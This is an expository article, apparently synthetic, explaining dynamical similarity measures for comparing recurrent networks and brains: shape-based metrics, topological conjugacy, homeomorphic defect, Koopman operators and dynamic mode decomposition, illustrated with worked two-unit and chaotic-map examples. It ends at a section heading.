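# Dynamical similarity measures for comparing the computations of neural networks

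## Networks as dynamical systems, and why the shape of activity is not enough

Dynamical similarity measures are methods for judging whether two neural networks compute in the same way, by comparing the rules by which their activity changes from one moment to the next. Most older measures compare the activity itself, as an arrangement of points in space. The networks may be artificial, such as two models trained on one memory task, or biological, in which case researchers know them only through recordings of their neurons. *Beyond Geometry* (Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, 2023) lists several uses for comparing networks, including testing a model against a brain, checking whether two individuals solve a problem alike, and realigning a brain-computer interface from one day to the next. It argues that comparing the rules is usually better than comparing the arrangement of activity.

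### A network of two units

A dynamical system is a set of states together with a rule for how the state changes with time. The state, as Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, define it, is the set of variables that fixes the future, given the present input, without any need for the past history. In a network of N units it is the list of the N activities, which is one point in an N-dimensional space. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, write the rule in continuous time as

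dx/dt = f(x(t), u(t)),

where x is the state and u is the input from outside. With the input absent or constant, f attaches an arrow to every state, giving the direction and speed of change there. The collection of arrows is the vector field, and the path that a state traces by following them is a trajectory. For a pendulum the state is a position and a velocity, and the vector field contains every swing the pendulum could make.

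A recurrent neural network is a dynamical system whose units feed back into one another. In discrete time a common form of its rule is

x(t+1) = φ(W x(t) + B u(t)),

where W holds the weights between units, B holds the weights from the input, and φ is a squashing function such as tanh that keeps activity within bounds. A further set of weights turns the state into an output.

Take two units that inhibit each other and receive no input. Leave out φ for now, which makes little difference near zero (tanh of 0.1 is 0.0997):

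x₁(t+1) = 0.6 x₁(t) − 0.3 x₂(t)
x₂(t+1) = −0.3 x₁(t) + 0.6 x₂(t)

Activity here is relative to a resting level, so it can be negative. From the state (1, 0), the rule leads to (0.6, −0.3), (0.45, −0.36) and then (0.378, −0.351). The rule leaves (0, 0) unchanged, so the origin is a fixed point. Every other trajectory approaches the origin, so it is also an attractor, a state or set of states to which nearby states are drawn.

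The path from (1, 0) bends, but it has two simple ingredients. When the two activities are equal, the rule multiplies both by 0.3, so that (1, 1) becomes (0.3, 0.3). When they are equal and opposite, it multiplies both by 0.9, so that (1, −1) becomes (0.9, −0.9). Directions that a matrix only stretches or shrinks are its eigenvectors, and the factors are its eigenvalues. Since (1, 0) is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), the state after t steps is

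½ · 0.3ᵗ · (1, 1) + ½ · 0.9ᵗ · (1, −1).

By the third step the shared part has almost gone, and what remains is the slowly fading difference between the units.

The eigenvalues of a linear rule determine its long-run behaviour. A magnitude below 1 means decay, a magnitude above 1 means growth, and a complex pair means the state rotates, which produces oscillation. (In continuous time, the boundary between decay and growth is a real part of 0.) A trained network is not linear, but it behaves almost linearly close to a fixed point. Vyas and colleagues describe the usual practice of studying it piecewise, with one linear approximation around each fixed point. *The effects of the post-delay epochs on working memory error reduction* (2025) gives a typical procedure, which starts from states that the network visits, follows the gradient to where the state changes most slowly, and checks the signs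 of the eigenvalues there. A fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others is a saddle. Driscoll and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, treat the fixed points as the skeleton of a network's computation. They add that whenever the input changes to a new constant value, the network becomes in effect a different autonomous system with its own fixed points.

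### Adding up evidence

The network can be made to decide whether left or right pulses came more often in a long stream by raising the weight of each unit onto itself from 0.6 to 0.7. The eigenvalues become 0.4 and exactly 1, so the difference between the units no longer fades. Every state of the form (c, −c) is now a fixed point, and these states form a line attractor. Suppose each left pulse adds 0.1 to unit 1 and subtracts 0.1 from unit 2, and each right pulse does the reverse. After five left pulses and three right ones, in any order, the network rests at (0.2, −0.2). *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) describes integration as inputs pushing the state along a continuous attractor, where its position is the running total. A recurrent network computes by its dynamics in the sense that its weights stay fixed throughout the task and only its position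 on the line stores the count.

Small changes to the weights produce other strategies. With the original self-weight of 0.6, the difference shrinks by a tenth at each step, so a pulse that arrived ten steps ago retains about 35 per cent of its effect. This network is a leaky integrator that favours recent evidence. With a self-weight of 0.8, the eigenvalue for the difference is 1.1 and the origin becomes a saddle. Restoring φ to tanh stops the runaway growth at two attractors, near (0.50, −0.50) and (−0.50, 0.50), and early evidence tips the state towards one of them. All three networks could answer "left" or "right" correctly on most trials. The perfect integrator is the fragile one, because the quality of integration degrades as the tuning becomes less exact, as Vyas and colleagues point out.

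### Measures that compare the shape of activity

Let X hold the activity of one network, with a row for each unit and a column for each time point, and let Y hold the activity of another network at the corresponding moments of the same trials. Each row has its mean subtracted. Comparing X and Y entry by entry would be useless because unit 7 in one network has no particular relation to unit 7 in the other. The standard representational similarity measures avoid this problem in different ways.

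Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares systems without matching their units. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed the method in *Representational similarity analysis*. For each system, it computes a table of the dissimilarities between every pair of activity patterns. It then compares the tables, usually by rank correlation.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) follows the same idea with dot products in place of dissimilarities. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that the overlap between the two tables of dot products equals the squared size of the matrix XYᵀ. With a normalisation, and in the present layout, this gives

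CKA(X, Y) = ‖XYᵀ‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with those before it. A common similarity score is the average of the correlations.

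Procrustes distance turns one cloud of points rigidly until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the gap that remains:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − CY‖ over all orthogonal matrices C,

where an orthogonal matrix (CᵀC = I) is a rotation or a reflection. If the networks differ in size, one can pad the smaller with zeros or reduce both to the same number of dimensions. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, recommend distances of this kind because they are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, which clustering algorithms rely on and which the usual scores from RSA, CKA and CCA can violate. The best C also has an exact solution. Multiplying out the square gives

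d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 · (sum of the singular values of XYᵀ).

Each measure has its own list of changes that leave the score alone:

| Measure | What it compares | Changes to one network's activity that do not affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distances, rank correlation) | Dissimilarities between pairs of states | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |
| CKA (linear) | Dot products between pairs of states | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |
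| CCA | Best-correlated weighted sums of units | Any invertible linear map |
| Procrustes distance | Positions of states after the best rigid turn | Rotation, reflection |

An angular version of Procrustes distance also removes overall scale, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) explains.

Researchers disagree about how much a similarity measure should ignore. CCA ignores any invertible linear map, which is defensible because a later layer can absorb the map's inverse into its weights and leave the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues accept this but still argue against using a measure with this invariance. They prove that once a network has at least as many units as there are examples, such a measure gives the same score for every representation of full rank. They also observe that the directions of largest variation tend to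 agree between networks trained from different initializations, so a measure that ignores scale loses meaningful information.

### What a shuffle leaves unchanged

None of these choices touches a property that all four measures share. CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance use the data only through XXᵀ, YYᵀ and XYᵀ. Every entry of these matrices is a sum over time points, and the order of the terms does not affect a sum. Shuffle the columns of X and the columns of Y by the same permutation P, and

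(XP)(YP)ᵀ = X P Pᵀ Yᵀ = XYᵀ.

In RSA, the shuffle rearranges both tables of dissimilarities in the same way, so the same pairs of numbers enter the correlation and the score does not change. Shuffling only one dataset would change the score, because RSA depends on how moments in the two datasets are paired. It does not depend on the order in which those moments occurred.

Shuffling the two-unit trajectory in time breaks the rule that generated it. The shuffled version might run from (1, 0) to (0.378, −0.351) and then back to (0.6, −0.3), which the original rule cannot produce. *Metastable attractors explain the variable timing of stable behavioral action sequences* (2020) uses this shuffle as a control on neural recordings, because permuting the population's spike counts in time preserves the correlations between neurons but destroys each neuron's correlation with its own past. *Dynamical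 similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) accordingly describes CKA and Procrustes distance as treating dynamics as static traces. Williams and colleagues found the same problem with spatial structure, because measures that flatten a convolutional layer into a plain list treat images with scrambled pixels as equivalent to coherent ones.

One response is to repair the older measures. *Long-Range Feedback Spiking Network Captures Dynamic and Static Representations* (2023) introduces a time-series version of RSA that arranges responses to a film in chronological order. This ordering is not enough by itself, because a score that treats all pairs of moments alike does not change when both sets of responses are shuffled in the same way.

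### Same rule, different shapes; same shapes, different rules

Ostrow and colleagues describe two errors that arise from using a measure of shape to judge dynamics. One is a false negative, in which two systems follow the same rule but the measure reports a difference. This can happen merely because the recordings sampled different states. For example, we can run the first two-unit network (self-weight 0.6) for four time points from (1, 1), then again from (1, −1) with the same weights. After centring, the Procrustes distance between the two recordings is 0.84, while the larger recording has a total size of only 1.09.

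The shape of activity can also differ because the second network expresses the same states in other coordinates. For example, cubing each activity turns 1, 0.6, 0.45 into 1, 0.216, 0.091. Cubing is reversible, so each trajectory of the old system corresponds to exactly one trajectory of the new one, and the fixed point stays a fixed point. No rotation or other linear map that CCA allows removes the distortion. Two systems are topologically conjugate if they match up to a continuous, reversible relabelling of this kind. Trained networks seem to differ in roughly this way. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) found in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* that CKA and a variant of CCA group recurrent networks by architecture, even among networks that Ostrow and colleagues interpret as sharing one arrangement of attractors.

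The evidence integrators can also produce the reverse case, a false positive. If the perfect integrator receives one left pulse at each step, it moves through (0, 0), (0.1, −0.1), (0.2, −0.2) and (0.3, −0.3). On the same input, the leaky network would fall behind because it loses a tenth of its state at each step. But if its pulses grow from 0.10 to 0.11 to 0.12, they offset that loss, and it passes through exactly the same points. X and Y are then identical, so the Procrustes distance is 0 and CKA is 1. The two networks' states differ only after the input stops, when the perfect integrator stays at (0.3, −0.3) and the leaky one decays to (0.27, −0.27) and then to (0.243, −0.243).

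The example also shows a limit of dynamical measures. If two recordings agree in every entry, no method that uses only those recordings can tell the networks apart, even if it takes time into account. Identifying the rule requires further information, such as a record of the inputs or small random disturbances that decay differently in the two networks. When Ostrow and colleagues compared leaky, perfect and two-attractor integrators with inputs tuned to make their average trajectories coincide, noise in the single trials made the comparison possible.

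### Lift, fit, compare

Most methods that compare dynamical rules have three steps. First, they lift the data, replacing the measured state with a longer list of quantities, such as past values or products of activities, in which the dynamics are closer to linear. Next, they fit a matrix that predicts the next entry of the lifted series from the present one. Finally, they compare the two systems' matrices, either by searching for the change of coordinates that best aligns them or by comparing their eigenvalues. Dynamical similarity analysis (Ostrow and colleagues) lifts the data with past values and searches for the rotation that best aligns the matrices. *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) mentions several methods that, without fitting a matrix, explicitly learn the change of coordinates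 between two systems by aligning their vector fields or trajectories.

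## Topological conjugacy as a criterion for the same computation

Topological conjugacy, the kind of match that the cubing example illustrated, has an exact definition. Let f be the rule of one system, so that f(x) is the state that follows x, and let g be the rule of another. The two are topologically conjugate if some relabelling h, from the states of the first to the states of the second, satisfies

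h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x,

or h∘f = g∘h for short. The relabelling must be a homeomorphism, which means that it pairs the states one to one, leaves none out, and is continuous in both directions. Running the first system for one step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling first and then running the second. Repeating the step gives h(fⁿ(x)) = gⁿ(h(x)), so h carries whole trajectories to whole trajectories in time with each other. For rules on an interval, *Topological conjugation of one dimensional maps* (2016) likens h to a change of scale on a graduated spring.

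*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) argues that conjugacy makes the idea of "same computation" precise, since it depends only on the transition rule and not on the coordinates used to describe the states. The paper also disputes that DSA detects conjugacy. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2025) likewise points out that two models can have qualitatively the same dynamics even if their fixed points are in different places.

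### The tent map and the logistic map

The standard example uses two chaotic rules on the interval from 0 to 1. The tent map T sends x to 2x if x is below ½ and to 2(1 − x) otherwise. The logistic map is L(x) = kx(1 − x), here with k = 4. The graph of the first is two straight lines, and the graph of the second is a parabola. Carney, González-Tokman and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved Autoencoder Conjugacy Network to Learn Chaotic Maps*, give the relabelling that takes tent states to logistic states:

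h(x) = sin²(πx/2).

To check it, apply L after h and use 2 sin θ cos θ = sin 2θ:

L(h(x)) = 4 sin²(πx/2) cos²(πx/2) = sin²(πx).

Applying T first gives h(2x) = sin²(πx) on the left half of the interval and h(2 − 2x) = sin²(π − πx), which also equals sin²(πx), on the right half. The two orders of composition therefore agree at every point. Since h rises continuously from 0 to 1, it is a homeomorphism.

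Starting from 0.2, the tent map goes to 0.4 and 0.8 and then alternates between those two states. The relabelling turns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 into 0.095, 0.345 and 0.905. The logistic map, started at 0.095, goes to 0.345 and 0.905 and then alternates between them. Over a long run, typical trajectories of the two maps differ in shape. The tent trajectory covers the interval evenly, with a variance of 1/12, while the logistic trajectory spends more time near the ends, with a variance of 1/8.

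Such formulas are rare. Skufca and Bollt (2006) remark in *Mostly Conjugate* that textbooks usually give no other complete example of a conjugacy between chaotic maps.

### What each kind of equivalence preserves

If p is a fixed point of f, then g(h(p)) = h(f(p)) = h(p), so h(p) is a fixed point of g. The same argument applied to fⁿ shows that cycles correspond to cycles of equal length. Because h is continuous in both directions, it maps trajectories that approach p to trajectories that approach h(p), so if p is attracting, h(p) is too. Conjugate systems on a closed, bounded set of states also have the same topological entropy, the exponential rate at which the number of distinguishable trajectories grows with their length. This entropy is ln 2 for both the tent map and the logistic map above.

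Systems in continuous time, called flows, allow a looser standard. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Equivalence of dynamical systems* defines two flows as topologically equivalent if a homeomorphism maps the trajectories of one onto those of the other and preserves the direction of time. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, write the condition as

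h(Φₜ(x)) = Ψ_τ(h(x)),

where Φₜ(x) is the state that the first flow reaches from x after time t, Ψ does the same for the second flow, and τ increases with t. Conjugacy is the special case τ = t. An oscillator that completes a cycle every second is equivalent to one that takes two seconds, but the two are not conjugate.

Smooth conjugacy is stricter because it requires h and its inverse to be differentiable. Differentiating h∘f = g∘h at a fixed point p gives

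Dh(p) · Df(p) = Dg(h(p)) · Dh(p),

where D stands for the matrix of partial derivatives. Since Dh(p) has an inverse, Df(p) and Dg(h(p)) are one linear map written in two coordinate systems, and their eigenvalues agree. The same holds along every cycle, and *Finite Periodic Data Rigidity For Two-Dimensional Area-Preserving Anosov Diffeomorphisms* (2024) notes that a mismatch on a single periodic orbit rules out a smooth conjugacy.

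| Property | Same under topological equivalence of flows? | Same under topological conjugacy? | Same under smooth conjugacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixed points and cycles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether each attracts or repels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Periods of the cycles | No | Yes | Yes |
| Topological entropy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eigenvalues at fixed points | No | No | Yes |

Chen and colleagues use smooth orbital equivalence, in which a smooth relabelling of states maps the trajectories of one system onto those of the other, but the speed along each trajectory may differ. The eigenvalues at corresponding fixed points then agree up to a common positive factor.

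The tent and logistic maps narrowly fail the smooth test. The tent map's fixed point at 2/3 corresponds to the logistic map's fixed point at 3/4, and both maps have slope −2 there. At the other fixed point, 0, the tent map has slope 2 and the logistic map has slope 4. The relabelling has slope zero at 0, so its inverse is not differentiable there.

Most conjugacies between chaotic systems are much rougher. For certain pairs of tent maps, Skufca and Bollt prove that h is strictly increasing but has zero slope almost everywhere. O'Hare (2023), in *Finite Data Rigidity for One-Dimensional Expanding Maps*, considers maps of a circle that push nearby points apart. Two of these maps are topologically conjugate exactly when they wrap the circle around itself the same number of times. For the conjugacy to be smooth, their derivatives must also match at every periodic orbit, which imposes infinitely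 many conditions.

### Two rates of decay

The gap between the topological and the smooth criterion already appears in the simplest systems. Let f(x) = 0.5x and g(x) = 0.8x. Both have one fixed point, at 0, and it attracts everything. Skufca and Bollt look for a conjugacy between two such linear rules in the form of a power, h(x) = sign(x)|x|^γ. Substituting it into the defining equation gives

h(0.5x) = 0.5^γ · h(x), which must equal 0.8 · h(x),

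so γ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322. The trajectory 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 becomes 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512, which is exactly the trajectory of g from 1. By the topological criterion these are the same system. Yet after ten steps the first retains 0.1 per cent of its starting value and the second about 11 per cent, a large difference if the value is a memory.

The power law is one of many conjugacies between them. Each positive trajectory of f, continued backwards as well as forwards, has exactly one state that is above 0.5 and no greater than 1. We can therefore map the interval from 0.5 to 1 onto the interval from 0.8 to 1 by any continuous increasing function and extend the map to all positive states through h(0.5x) = 0.8h(x). *Discrete holomorphic local dynamical systems* (2009) builds conjugacies in the complex plane in this way, ring by ring around the fixed point. The same construction works for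 any rate of decay.

A smooth relabelling cannot remove the difference. If h had a finite, nonzero slope s at 0, the derivative equation would give 0.5s = 0.8s, which is impossible. The power law avoids this contradiction only because its slope at 0 is infinite.

A method that assigns these two systems a positive distance therefore measures something finer than topological conjugacy. For example, fitting a linear rule to a recording of each would give coefficients of 0.5 and 0.8, and comparing those would distinguish the systems. A researcher may well want that distinction, but a positive distance from such a method is not evidence that the systems differ topologically.

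### Where the criterion is too strict

A homeomorphism cannot change the number of dimensions. If we attach a third unit to a two-unit network, connect it to nothing and let its activity die away, the enlarged network is not conjugate to the original, although it computes nothing new. The same problem arises when we compare networks of different sizes, or a model with a brain.

Two networks of the same size can fail to be conjugate because of directions the readout ignores. Swapping the two weights of the original two-unit network (self-weight 0.6, inhibition 0.3) changes the eigenvalue for the shared activity from 0.3 to −0.3 and leaves the eigenvalue for the difference at 0.9. If the readout takes only the difference between the units, both networks give the same output at every step when started from the same state. But the second network's update reverses the orientation of the plane,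 while the first's preserves it. No homeomorphism can remove that difference, so the networks are not conjugate.

The criterion can also class two networks as different when behaviour changes only gradually between them. With tanh restored and inhibition still at 0.3, a network with a self-weight of 0.699 has one attractor. At 0.701, it has two attractors, with a saddle at the origin between them. This change is a bifurcation, which Trede and colleagues describe as topological by definition. But if both networks started from the same difference between their units, they would differ by at most about 4 per cent after 20 steps, so any experiment of that length would have trouble telling them apart.

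### Where it is too lax

Conjugacy ignores some properties that matter to a computation, including some of its timing. For example, speed is part of the task for a network that must respond before a deadline. Topological equivalence discards even more of the timing, as Kuznetsov (2023) acknowledges in *Topological Equivalence, Bifurcations, and Structural Stability of Dynamical Systems*.

Leaving out inputs is a more serious problem. Suppose two perfect integrators have the same internal weights, but in the second, a left pulse moves the state twice as far as a right pulse. Without input, their update rules are identical, so they are conjugate with h as the identity map. Given three left pulses and five right pulses, however, the first network correctly outputs "right" and the second outputs "left". Reversing the signs of the readout weights also changes every answer without changing the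 update rule.

One repair is to require a single h to match the systems' dynamics, inputs and readouts. With inputs u and readouts r and s, the conditions become h(f(x, u)) = g(h(x), u) and r(x) = s(h(x)). These conditions exclude both counterexamples, but they make the criterion even stricter, so it is still too strict for networks with idle units.

### Weaker relations

Semiconjugacy drops the requirement that h be one to one. The course notes *Lecture 8* define a semiconjugacy as a map φ that reaches every state of the second system and satisfies φ∘f = g∘φ. Several states of the first system may share one image, so φ can merge states that the second system does not distinguish. Carney and colleagues mention that the doubling map, which sends x to 2x and drops any whole part, is semiconjugate to the logistic map. One suitable φ is sin²(πx), which gives x and 1 − x the same image. It maps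 the doubling map's four-state cycle of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 onto the logistic map's two-state cycle of 0.345 and 0.905.

Semiconjugacy handles the idle directions well. The map φ(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ reduces both of the two-unit networks above to the same one-dimensional rule, d → 0.9d. Two networks can reasonably be said to perform the same computation if they share a reduced system that keeps whatever the readout uses. Without that condition, any two systems would count as performing the same computation, because every system is semiconjugate to a single state that never changes.

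A different relaxation requires conjugacy only on the attractors. It ignores transients and often removes the mismatch in dimension, since networks of 50 and 500 units may both settle on a ring. It suits networks that hold a memory on the attractor. It is useless for a leaky integrator, because the attractor is a single point and all the computation happens as the network approaches it.

Another criterion requires only that the two systems produce the same output for every sequence of inputs. This matches the everyday sense of computing the same function, but it does not constrain the mechanism, which is usually the reason for comparing dynamics. Linear systems are an exception, because a result from control theory applies when two of them have the same input-output behaviour and neither contains directions that the input cannot reach or the readout cannot detect. In that case, an invertible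 linear map carries one system to the other.

### Mostly conjugate systems

Each of these relations either holds or fails, and real models almost never exactly match the systems they represent. Skufca and Bollt (2008), in *A concept of homeomorphic defect for defining mostly conjugate dynamical systems*, proposed an early graded version. They keep the equation f∘g₁ = g₂∘f, where f is now the change of coordinates and g₁ and g₂ are the rules, but don't require f to be a homeomorphism. They call any solution f a "commuter" and score how far it is from being a homeomorphism.

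To find a commuter, they begin with an arbitrary function F on the interval and repeatedly replace it by

F_new(x) = g₂⁻¹(F(g₁(x))).

Because g₂ folds the interval, its inverse has several branches, and the modeller chooses which branch to use on each part of the interval. For tent maps, Skufca and Bollt prove that each iteration shrinks the distance between any two candidate functions by a fixed factor, so the procedure converges to a single function. If the maps are conjugate and the branches match, this function is the conjugacy. Otherwise it has gaps or folds, which mark trajectories of one system with no proper counterpart in the other.

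The homeomorphic defect is a weighted average of four quantities: the share of the target states that f misses, the extent to which f sends different states to the same place, the largest jump in f, and the largest jump in its inverse. In their examples, Skufca and Bollt weight the four equally and use simplified estimates of each:

| Pair of maps | Approximate defect |
|---|---|
| Two nearly conjugate tent maps | 0.016 |
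| A map with two humps and a tent map of similar height | 0.074 |
| The same two-humped map and a much lower tent map | 0.009 |
| Two maps that differ only by a hump on a transient region | 0.03 |
| The logistic map with k = 3.84 and a tent map | 0.006 |

The defect can reveal a similarity that comparing the maps' values would miss. The two-humped map's values are closer to those of the taller tent map, but once trajectories have settled, it folds its states much as the lower tent map does, so its defect is smaller relative to the lower map. Entropy would be a poor substitute for the defect because a small change to a map can greatly increase its entropy. Skufca and Bollt add a fine sawtooth to the logistic map, which barely changes its values but raises the entropy associated with its typical trajectories from ln 2 to ln 10, and steeper teeth can raise it without limit.

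The pair with the smallest defect in the table shows that two maps can have a low score and still differ completely in long-run behaviour. At k = 3.84, almost every trajectory of the logistic map ends in a stable cycle of three states, while the tent map is chaotic. The score is low because the commuter collapses whole intervals of starting states to single points, but the simplified estimate counts only the longest such interval.

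Skufca and Bollt also acknowledge that a defect of zero does not guarantee conjugacy, that the score can depend on which system comes first, and that they work only with one-dimensional maps whose equations they know. Glaz (2024) adds that the approach presupposes a transformation that already makes the trajectories match. The defect also misses the same differences as conjugacy, because it is zero for any homeomorphism, including the power law that turns x → 0.5x into x → 0.8x.

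## Koopman operators and dynamic mode decomposition

To test whether two networks are conjugate, researchers must search all continuous, reversible functions for a relabelling h. If they have only recordings, they also don't know the rules f and g. The Koopman operator makes both problems more manageable. It describes how measurements of a system's state change, and it is always linear. Bernard Koopman introduced it in 1931 for the energy-conserving systems of classical mechanics, and a 2005 paper by Igor Mezić helped begin its use on data.

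### A linear operator for a nonlinear rule

An observable is a function u that assigns a number to each state, such as one unit's activity or its square. The Koopman operator K turns u into another observable, the value that u will have one step later:

(Ku)(x) = u(f(x)).

The logistic map L(x) = 4x(1 − x) is not linear, since L(0.2) + L(0.4) is 1.6 while L(0.6) is 0.96. Its Koopman operator is linear all the same. For any rule f, any observables u and v, and any numbers a and b,

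K(au + bv)(x) = a·u(f(x)) + b·v(f(x)) = a(Ku)(x) + b(Kv)(x).

The rule f only determines where we evaluate u and v, so they add in the same way whatever f is. The drawback is that, while a state of the logistic map is one number, the observables on those states form an infinite-dimensional space.

An eigenfunction is an observable φ, not zero everywhere, that K multiplies by a number λ, its eigenvalue. Along any trajectory, φ is therefore multiplied by λᵗ after t steps. As for a matrix, the magnitude of λ gives growth or decay, and its angle in the complex plane gives the frequency. If a step lasts 10 milliseconds, an eigenvalue of 0.9 means decay with a time constant of about 95 milliseconds. An eigenvalue with magnitude 0.9 and an angle of 45 degrees adds an oscillation that takes eight steps to complete, a frequency of 12.5 hertz. Dividing ln(λ) by the step length Δt converts the eigenvalue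 to a rate in continuous time, so recordings with different sampling rates can be compared. However, Germain, Flamary and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein Metric for Operator Representations of Dynamical Systems* that no method can use the data to distinguish systems that differ only in components too fast for the sampling to resolve.

In the first two-unit network (self-weight 0.6, inhibition 0.3), x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are eigenfunctions with eigenvalues 0.3 and 0.9. Products of eigenfunctions are also eigenfunctions, so (x₁ − x₂)² has eigenvalue 0.81 and (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) has eigenvalue 0.27. The Koopman operator therefore has infinitely many eigenvalues, even though the network is linear and has only two.

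### An exact finite example

Consider the nonlinear rule

x → 0.9x
y → 0.5y + x².

If we add z = x² to the list of observables, then z → 0.81z, and the second line becomes y → 0.5y + z, so x, y and z together follow a linear rule. Its matrix F has rows (0.9, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 1) and (0, 0, 0.81). Because all entries below the diagonal are zero, the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81.

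From the state (1, 0), the original rule leads to (0.9, 1), (0.81, 1.31) and (0.729, 1.3111). The matrix takes (1, 0, 1) through the same values of x and y, with no approximation. The eigenfunctions are x, x² and y − x²/0.31. The last one has eigenvalue 0.5, so the vertical gap between the state and the parabola y = x²/0.31 halves at every step. Combining the eigenfunctions gives an exact formula for y when the start is (1, 0):

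y(t) = (0.81ᵗ − 0.5ᵗ) / 0.31.

The method works because the weighted sums of x, y and x² form an invariant subspace, meaning that applying K to any of them gives another weighted sum of x, y and x². *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Brunton, Brunton and colleagues, 2015) describes a family of continuous-time systems in which one variable decays independently and a polynomial in that variable drives the other. For these systems, the weighted sums of the two variables and the powers that occur in the polynomial form an invariant subspace.

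### Why most systems have no such list

For the logistic map, K takes x to 4x − 4x², so the list needs x². Applying K to x² produces x⁴, and the degree doubles each time, so no finite list of powers is enough. Other functions would not help. The map has cycles of every length, and a list that includes the state would turn each of them into a cycle of the same length in the linear system. But a finite matrix can have cycles of only finitely many lengths, because the possible lengths depend on which of its eigenvalues are roots of 1.

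Several isolated fixed points usually cause the same failure, but not always. *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria* (Arathoon and Kvalheim, 2023) constructs smooth systems in two or more dimensions that have any chosen finite number of isolated fixed points and still admit a finite list containing the state. Brunton and colleagues had claimed that such systems are impossible, arguing that a linear system has a single fixed point, but a linear system can also have a whole line of them, as the perfect integrator does.

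The claim holds for the two-attractor decision network (self-weight 0.8, with tanh). From (c, −c), for any positive c, however small, this network ends near (0.50, −0.50), while from the saddle at (0, 0) it never moves. Suppose a finite list of continuous observables followed a linear rule. When the trajectories of a linear system settle, their end points depend continuously on their starting points. As c shrinks to zero, the observables' starting values approach their values at the saddle, so their final values must approach those values too. But the final values are the same for every positive c, because the network always ends at the same attractor. The observables must therefore have identical values at the attractor and the saddle, which is impossible if they include the activities.

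*Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* (Liu, Ozay and Sontag, 2023) proves a general version for continuous time. A trajectory's limit set is the set of states it approaches or keeps returning to in the long run, such as a fixed point or a cycle. If a connected region has more than one limit set but at most countably many, and every trajectory stays in a closed, bounded part of the region, then no continuous, one-to-one lifting makes the system linear in finitely many dimensions. The theorem does not cover the Arathoon–Kvalheim counterexample with two fixed points, because some of its trajectories are unbounded.

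Restricting the region of state space can restore a finite list of observables that evolve linearly and identify the state. The system dx/dt = x − x³ has attractors at −1 and 1 and a repelling fixed point at 0. Away from 0, the observable x⁻² − 1 decays exponentially at exactly rate 2, and the sign of x never changes. Together these two observables identify the state, but the first is infinite at 0. A limit cycle doesn't by itself rule out a finite list either. Liu and colleagues give a planar system with a limit cycle whose dynamics become linear in three observables once they remove the fixed point inside the cycle.

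The theorem usually applies to networks with several memories or decisions, so a finite matrix fitted to one of them is an approximation, however much data is used. Liu and colleagues also show that no matrix can exactly fit the values of a continuous lifting that distinguishes two limit sets if the samples are dense enough in space and time.

### Fitting the matrix

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) estimates a linear rule for how a system changes over time from data, without needing the system's equations. Peter Schmid and Joern Sesterhenn presented it in 2008 as a way to extract patterns from fluid flows, and Clarence Rowley and colleagues connected it to the Koopman operator in 2009.

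The method first arranges the recording in two matrices. The columns of X are the states x₁ to x_M, and the columns of X′ are the states one step later. For a single continuous recording, X′ is X shifted by one time point. DMD then looks for the matrix A that minimises the total squared prediction error ‖X′ − AX‖². The solution is

A = X′X⁺,

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. When XXᵀ is invertible, this equals X′Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. The factor X′Xᵀ pairs each state with its successor, so A, unlike CKA or Procrustes distance, depends on the order of the recording. For the first two-unit network, the states (1, 0), (0.6, −0.3) and (0.45, −0.36) are enough to recover the weights 0.6 and −0.3 exactly.

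Real recordings rarely determine A so neatly. With 500 neurons and 200 time points, infinitely many matrices fit the data perfectly. The usual remedy is a singular value decomposition, which writes X as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are orthogonal patterns of activity, the diagonal entries of Σ are their sizes, and V records how much of each pattern is present at each time. DMD keeps only the r largest patterns and fits a smaller matrix for their dynamics:

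Ã = U_rᵀ X′ V_r Σ_r⁻¹.

Truncation matters because the last factor would multiply any noise in the direction of a pattern of size 0.01 by 100. The choice of rank r can considerably change a comparison between networks.

The eigenvalues λₖ of Ã estimate growth and frequency. Multiplying its eigenvectors by U_r gives the modes vₖ, patterns across the neurons that decay, grow or oscillate as a unit. The fitted model is

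x(t) ≈ b₁λ₁ᵗv₁ + … + b_rλ_rᵗv_r,

where the coefficients bₖ depend on the initial state. A variant, DMD with control, adds a term for known inputs.

### Choosing the observables

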